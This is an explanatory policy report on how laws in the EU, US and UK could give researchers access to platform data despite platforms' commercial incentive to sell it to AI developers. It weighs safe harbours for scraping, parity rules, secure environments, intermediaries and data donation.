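Article 40's duty to share data depends on how many people in the EU use a service, regardless of what the service does with their posts. Reddit sold data for more than two and a half years before Article 40 applied to it. A specialist forum with five million users could license its whole archive to an AI developer and refuse every academic who asked. Such forums can be very important for research on subjects like eating disorders or extremism, because the people involved may avoid the largest platforms.

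Researchers anywhere can apply for public data, but their work has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU. An American team could use Article 40(12) to compare how Facebook treats teenagers in Ohio and in Ireland, but not to study Ohio alone.

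## Which other rules would change the incentive?

A study of only Ohio teenagers would need an American law, and Congress hasn't passed one. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), or PATA. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, reintroduced it on 1 December 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In August 2026, a summary by the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, also titled *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, still listed the bill as "introduced", with no recorded votes. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

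Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to set up a system giving researchers access to data for studying online safety, but doesn't require it to, and the government hasn't done so. Ofcom, the communications regulator, described three options that summer in *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*: clearer guidance on what the law already permits, new duties on platforms with a regulator to enforce them, or an independent intermediary. Orben and colleagues complained in June 2026 that the government still had no implementation plan, and none appears to have followed by December.

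A new rule changes a platform's commercial incentive only if it weakens one of the platform's reasons for refusing to share data with researchers. Those reasons are that copies may leak to AI developers, companies may pose as researchers, posts may be worth more later, and a platform with its own AI wants to keep the data from rivals. Fear of damaging findings is a separate motive, and some of the proposals address it better than they address the commercial reasons.

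### Protection for researchers who scrape

Coons drafted a detailed safe harbour in 2025 as an amendment to a child-protection bill in the U.S. Senate. It would stop a platform from suing anyone who collects public posts or adverts for a research or journalism project, even if the collection breaks the platform's terms. The project must aim to inform the public about matters of public concern, and researchers couldn't use, keep or pass on the data for any other purpose. They would also have to take reasonable steps to protect people's privacy.

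The draft treats posts behind a login as public if anyone can open an account, so X couldn't avoid the requirements by hiding posts from people who aren't logged in. It also protects accounts that researchers create for a study. A team could set one up to look like a 13-year-old's and record which videos the platform recommends. The Commerce Department would write rules to keep these accounts from misleading other users and to stop scrapers from overloading a site.

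PATA contains a similar protection. In Britain, an independent expert group called the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce recommended clearer guidance on scraping in its final report of September 2026. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says a statutory safe harbour could follow in the medium term. Guidance might reassure a university's lawyers, but it wouldn't stop a platform from suing for breach of contract.

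A safe harbour removes the threat of a lawsuit, which platforms can use to push researchers towards a paid API, but it does not remove any of the commercial reasons for refusing to share data. Coons's draft restricts lawsuits but does not cover CAPTCHAs or blocked addresses, so a platform that feared leaks could respond with stronger technical barriers.

Platforms' best objection is that nobody checks who uses the protection. An AI developer could scrape a billion posts, publish a short paper about them and call it research. Under the draft, the developer would lose its protection as soon as it used the posts to build a product. That rule would help a platform in court, but the platform would first have to find out how the developer had used the posts. A law could make cheating harder by requiring researchers to register a project before they start, without having to wait for approval, so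 that a company caught scraping couldn't invent a research project afterwards.

Lancieri and colleagues also want laws that let courts dismiss weak lawsuits early if the suits are meant to discourage criticism. Most American states have such laws, but they protect academics unevenly.

### Free access to a limited share of posts

Researchers' fees were never worth much to platforms, so a rule making access free would remove the least important commercial reason for refusing. The risk of leaks would stay the same, or grow if more teams applied.

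A platform could instead charge what it costs to supply the data. The European Commission has said that this is the most a platform could charge if EU law allowed fees at all. A cost-based fee would answer the complaint that platforms have to subsidise other people's research, and a research funder could pay it. But the platform would calculate the cost itself, and could inflate it by, for example, dividing the salaries of a whole engineering team among twenty universities. A regulator could prevent this by setting a standard price per million posts, though it would have little evidence to base the price on. The British government acknowledges in the impact assessment for its access powers, published by the UK Parliament, that there is "very limited evidence" on how much staff time compliance would take, and that the true costs could be far below its estimates.

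A platform also gives up less if the duty covers fewer posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* framework of November 2025 is limited to "high-influence" public data, which includes widely seen posts, the accounts of politicians, governments and other notable people, and business accounts and adverts. Platforms would supply this data through a regularly updated API or archive and answer custom requests for anything more specific. Researchers could also scrape the data to check what the platform gave them.

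The institute chose this narrow scope mainly to protect privacy, but it would also protect data sales. A developer that licenses Reddit's data wants billions of ordinary conversations, and announcements by ministers and celebrities are a poor substitute for them. The drawback is that a lot of harm comes from posts that are not widely seen, such as a scam that reaches 300 pensioners. The institute replies that its framework is a minimum and that thresholds should vary by country and language, because a viral post in the United States reveals little about online discussion in Albania.

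PATA has a similar threshold but might give away more data. According to PolicyRisk, posts seen by at least 10,000 people, or published by accounts with at least 25,000 followers, would go into a public repository, which AI developers could read as easily as academics. Popular threads on a site like Reddit could pass 10,000 readers, so the repository might contain some of what Google and OpenAI now pay for. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting bulk downloads to registered researchers.

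Advertising records are the easiest data to get platforms to share, because AI developers have little use for them. NetLab UFRJ's *Recommendations* calls for platforms to give free access to all their advertising data through both APIs and ordinary search pages.

### Giving researchers what customers get

Platforms' paying customers already have much of what researchers want. Burnat and Davidson audited X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta up to the end of 2024 and rated commercial partners' access as "extensive" at all four, while research access had shrunk.

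A parity rule would require a platform that sells a type of data to an outside company to offer the same data to independent researchers. This rule is inferred from the platforms' incentives and doesn't come from the American or British proposals. If Reddit sold Google a live feed of all new comments and later edits, a team studying election rumours could ask for the same feed for the forums it needed.

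The rule would have to equalise access to data rather than prices, since few researchers could afford what businesses pay X.

Parity would make it much harder for a platform to argue that posts are too sensitive for a university but safe for a paying customer. It wouldn't reduce the risk of leaks, and it would add a cost to every sale. Platforms could therefore object that parity puts those that license data at a disadvantage to those that keep it for themselves. For example, Meta would owe researchers little because it has no publicly known deals with AI developers, and X could pass posts to Grok without selling them.

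The cost seems too small to stop a platform from selling data. In the invented example of 500 research teams, providing access through a secure environment cost the platform an average of 1 percent of its licence income a year. The loophole for in-house AI is more serious. Lawmakers could close part of it by counting a transfer to a sister company as a sale, and the rest by applying the rule to any platform that trains a general AI model on its users' posts. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026) made a related request in evidence to a House of Commons committee, that rules on research access cover AI systems as well as social networks.

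Enforcing parity would require knowing what platforms sell. A disclosure rule could make each platform publish the names of its data customers, what they receive, what they may do with it and whether they must remove deleted posts. This proposal is also an inference from the incentives. Disclosure alone wouldn't remove any commercial reason for refusing researchers, but it would help outsiders test the reasons platforms give, for example by showing that a company that cites privacy sells the same records to an advertising firm.

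Publishing prices could weaken a platform in its next negotiation, or help platforms coordinate to keep prices high. The platform could report prices to a regulator in confidence and publish everything else. Lancieri and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for academics. They want journals to publish the agreements under which researchers obtained their data, possibly without the price if the researchers bought it.

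### Secure environments and an independent intermediary

A secure environment deals with leaks most directly, because researchers never hold a copy. It also suits a platform that thinks its posts may become more valuable, since the platform can end access later without recovering any files.

Burnat and Davidson would combine secure environments with differential privacy, a technique that adds small random errors to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data contributed to them. The system might report 1,013 abusive replies instead of the true 1,008. An error of five hardly matters in a total that large but would ruin a study of ten people. In Finland, according to Lancieri and colleagues, researchers who want detailed health records have to show that totals and averages couldn't answer their question.

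The company being studied often runs the secure environment, so it can see what researchers are working on, delay their programs and leave out data without their noticing. Researchers have already complained of delays at TikTok. They could catch some omissions by scraping a small sample for comparison, but it would be better to have someone else run the environment.

The Taskforce's most ambitious proposal would change the incentive. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes a new body, created by law, that would accredit researchers, set rules for handling data and arrange secure access. A team studying self-harm videos could apply once and get data from both TikTok and Instagram. Boutopoulou says the body could supply data that scraping and user donations can't reach, such as records held only by the platform.

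An intermediary would weaken more of the reasons for refusal than any other proposal. It would distinguish researchers from customers so that platforms don't have to, and its secure environment would reduce leaks. It would also stop platforms from turning down critics, which neither free access nor a secure environment does by itself. A platform that builds its own AI would still have to trust the intermediary to keep its posts away from competitors.

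The intermediary doesn't need to store everything. It could approve a project, have the platform supply only the data for that project, and delete them when the work is finished. This would avoid putting several companies' most sensitive data in a single store, which platforms could fairly object would attract hackers. Universities might worry more about the wait, because the Taskforce wants to settle the law and governance first and build the intermediary in stages. In the meantime, it wants to improve scraping and data donation.

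Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms face UK push for researcher data access*, warned that ministers might hesitate to impose new duties on American companies while relations with the United States were tense. But on 30 October 2026 the High Court ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give Ofcom a large amount of data about how they moderate harmful content (Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*). The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's new power to demand such data. The companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. The data will go to Ofcom, not to researchers, but judges may be just as sceptical if platforms complain about the cost of a research system.

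### Data that users donate

European and British privacy law lets people get a copy of the data a platform holds about them and take it elsewhere. They can give that copy to researchers, a method called data donation. Megan Wood would like to use it in the Born in Bradford study.

The Taskforce's report recommends standardising the process first. Later, people could authorise a researcher to make the request for them, and eventually donate new data continuously. Boutopoulou thinks the 2025 Act's "Smart Data" framework might one day let users send their records through an API. The Open Data Institute reports that experts at a London workshop in March 2026 listed data donation as one of four approaches already in use.

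Data donation weakens the platform's control because users decide whether to share their records. It poses little threat to data sales, since the records of 2,000 teenagers can't replace an archive of billions of posts. Continuous donation on a large scale might threaten those sales. If users could send their records to anyone, an AI developer could offer to pay each of them a few dollars a month. Platforms would dislike this, but the people who wrote the posts would get some of the money.

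A serious drawback of data donation is the cost of recruiting people. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics says a robust sample takes a lot of money and time. If one person in twenty agreed to take part, a study of 2,000 people would need 40,000 invitations, and those who agreed might use social media quite differently from those who refused. The Taskforce found that the files people receive are often incomplete or hard to interpret, so better tools would lower the cost, but they wouldn't make the volunteers any more typical. Donation is therefore best for questions about what particular people saw, which scraping can't answer, and much worse for measuring how common something is across a whole platform.

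### Keeping AI developers out without banning research that trains models

If AI developers could get free training data through research access, the platforms' main commercial fear would come true. A complete ban on training models with research data would prevent this, but it would also stop social scientists from training the small models they use to sort posts. Lancieri and colleagues argue that when lawmakers change the rules on data access for AI developers, they should reconsider the rules for researchers at the same time.

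Lawmakers can limit what people do with the data, who may apply, or where the data stay.

| Limit on | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Effect on research that trains models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open use of the posts in a commercial product | Secret misuse after a download | Allowed if the model serves the study |
| Applicants | Requests from AI companies | Misuse by academics with start-ups, or by nonprofits that build AI | Allowed, but only for people at approved institutions |
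| Location | Copying of the archive | A trained model may reproduce posts it has memorised | Allowed if the environment has enough computing power |

Coons's safe harbour depends on the purpose of the work. A team that trained a model to measure abuse of female politicians would be informing the public, so its work should qualify. Selling the model to a content-moderation company probably would not qualify. It is harder to say whether a team would qualify if it published its model for free so that others could check the results, because companies could use the model too.

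A law could handle that case by setting different rules for models depending on what they produce. A classifier labels a post as abusive or harmless, and nobody can turn those labels into a rival to ChatGPT. A model that writes text in the style of Reddit users is much closer to what Reddit's customers pay to build. The law could let researchers publish classifiers that don't reveal the original posts, but require them to keep text-generating models inside a secure environment. This distinction is inferred from what AI developers buy, and neither the American nor the British proposals appear to make it.

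Limits on applicants are simpler to apply but less precise. PATA would admit researchers at American universities and nonprofits for non-commercial projects, according to PolicyRisk. An earlier version required a university affiliation, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so an organisation's legal form is weak evidence of what it will do with a dataset. These limits also exclude reporters at commercial newspapers, who don't want to train chatbots but have published some of the most embarrassing findings about platforms.

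Keeping the data in one place is the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Researchers could train a model inside the environment and take out only its measurements, such as the share of posts it classed as spam. If they wanted to take out the model too, someone would have to check whether it could reproduce the posts. Training also needs expensive chips, so unless a funder or the platform paid for them, small universities would be unable to use their legal right to train models.

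The amount of data matters as much as any of these limits. Five million posts of 30 words each contain 150 million words. That is less than 0.01% of the text used to train a model on two trillion words, so a developer would gain almost nothing from a typical study's dataset. Reddit's whole archive of 26 billion posts and comments would contain about 780 billion words at the same average length. Size is a good first guide to the risk, although a small set of expert answers can be unusually useful.

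Larger requests should therefore require stronger safeguards. Researchers could download a sample of posts if they agreed to use it only for a stated purpose, while complete archives stayed in a secure environment. Live feeds need separate treatment because companies that run AI search products will pay for fresh posts. Delaying a feed by a week would make it nearly worthless to those companies, but it would also prevent a research team from tracking a false rumour on election day. The Taskforce stresses that this kind of research needs direct access through APIs, so a law could give approved teams a live feed on a narrow subject and delay everything else.

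### The platforms' case against compulsory access

American platforms could challenge a duty to share data by invoking the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide research, would give them some support, because the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. But the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose them.

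This argument is much stronger for ranking signals than for public posts, because a company develops its ranking system and keeps it secret, while users own their posts and anyone can read them. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by letting platforms recover their costs and by keeping trade secrets in a secure environment. Free access may therefore be harder to defend in an American court than access at cost.

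Platforms can also argue that they will invest less if they have to share what they build. That is plausible for something expensive, such as a large set of videos hand-labelled by staff, but less so for ordinary posts, which users write for free and whose hosting costs are covered by advertising revenue. Reddit earns only a small share of its revenue from licensing, and it would keep nearly all of that money as long as researchers' copies didn't leak.

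PATA would also give platforms legal protection when they share data under its privacy and security rules, according to PolicyRisk. This would weaken one of the best non-commercial reasons for refusing, the fear of being blamed for another Cambridge Analytica. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) lists child-safety groups, Mozilla and the American Psychological Association among the bill's supporters, but no large social media company.

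### Who decides which questions count?

In HIIG's *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote* (2024), Tobias Mast and Martin Fertmann, of a German media research institute, object that access laws give researchers too little freedom. They argue that such laws are based on the assumption that the state already knows what society needs to find out. As they read the Digital Services Act, a researcher could get data to study whether a platform contributes to anorexia, but an epidemiologist couldn't get movement data to study whether a lockdown slowed a disease. Germany had a broader rule, since repealed, that covered any research into how people communicate on platforms.

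They expect scholars to either adapt their questions to fit the law or go without data. Defenders of the law can reply that it doesn't forbid any research and leaves the epidemiologist no worse off than before. That would be more convincing if platforms had kept their voluntary access open. The Knight-Georgetown Institute told Ofcom that several platforms restricted existing access as legal duties emerged, which left researchers with a "net loss" of data. The duties may not have caused those restrictions, since platforms also had financial reasons for them.

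Limiting the permitted research topics does little to protect a platform's data sales. Mast and Fertmann concede that each extra person with access could pass data to a competitor, but they consider this a weak reason to restrict topics. A linguist is no more likely to leak a dataset than someone who studies disinformation. Restricting topics reduces the number of applicants, but a secure environment lowers the risk from each applicant without the state having to choose what they study.

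Britain's power covers only research into online safety, so it would exclude most linguists and economists. The American bill, PATA, is open to a wider range of public-interest projects, but the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, would have to approve each one. PolicyRisk says the bill would also bar courts from reviewing those decisions, which would leave a researcher with little recourse if the agency rejected a project for political reasons.

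Coons's safe harbour gives researchers the most freedom because nobody has to approve their projects in advance. It bars the Commerce Department from narrowing the phrase "matters of public concern" and stops government agencies from demanding researchers' data to investigate individual users. But a linguist sued for scraping posts might still have to persuade a judge that regional slang is a matter of public concern.
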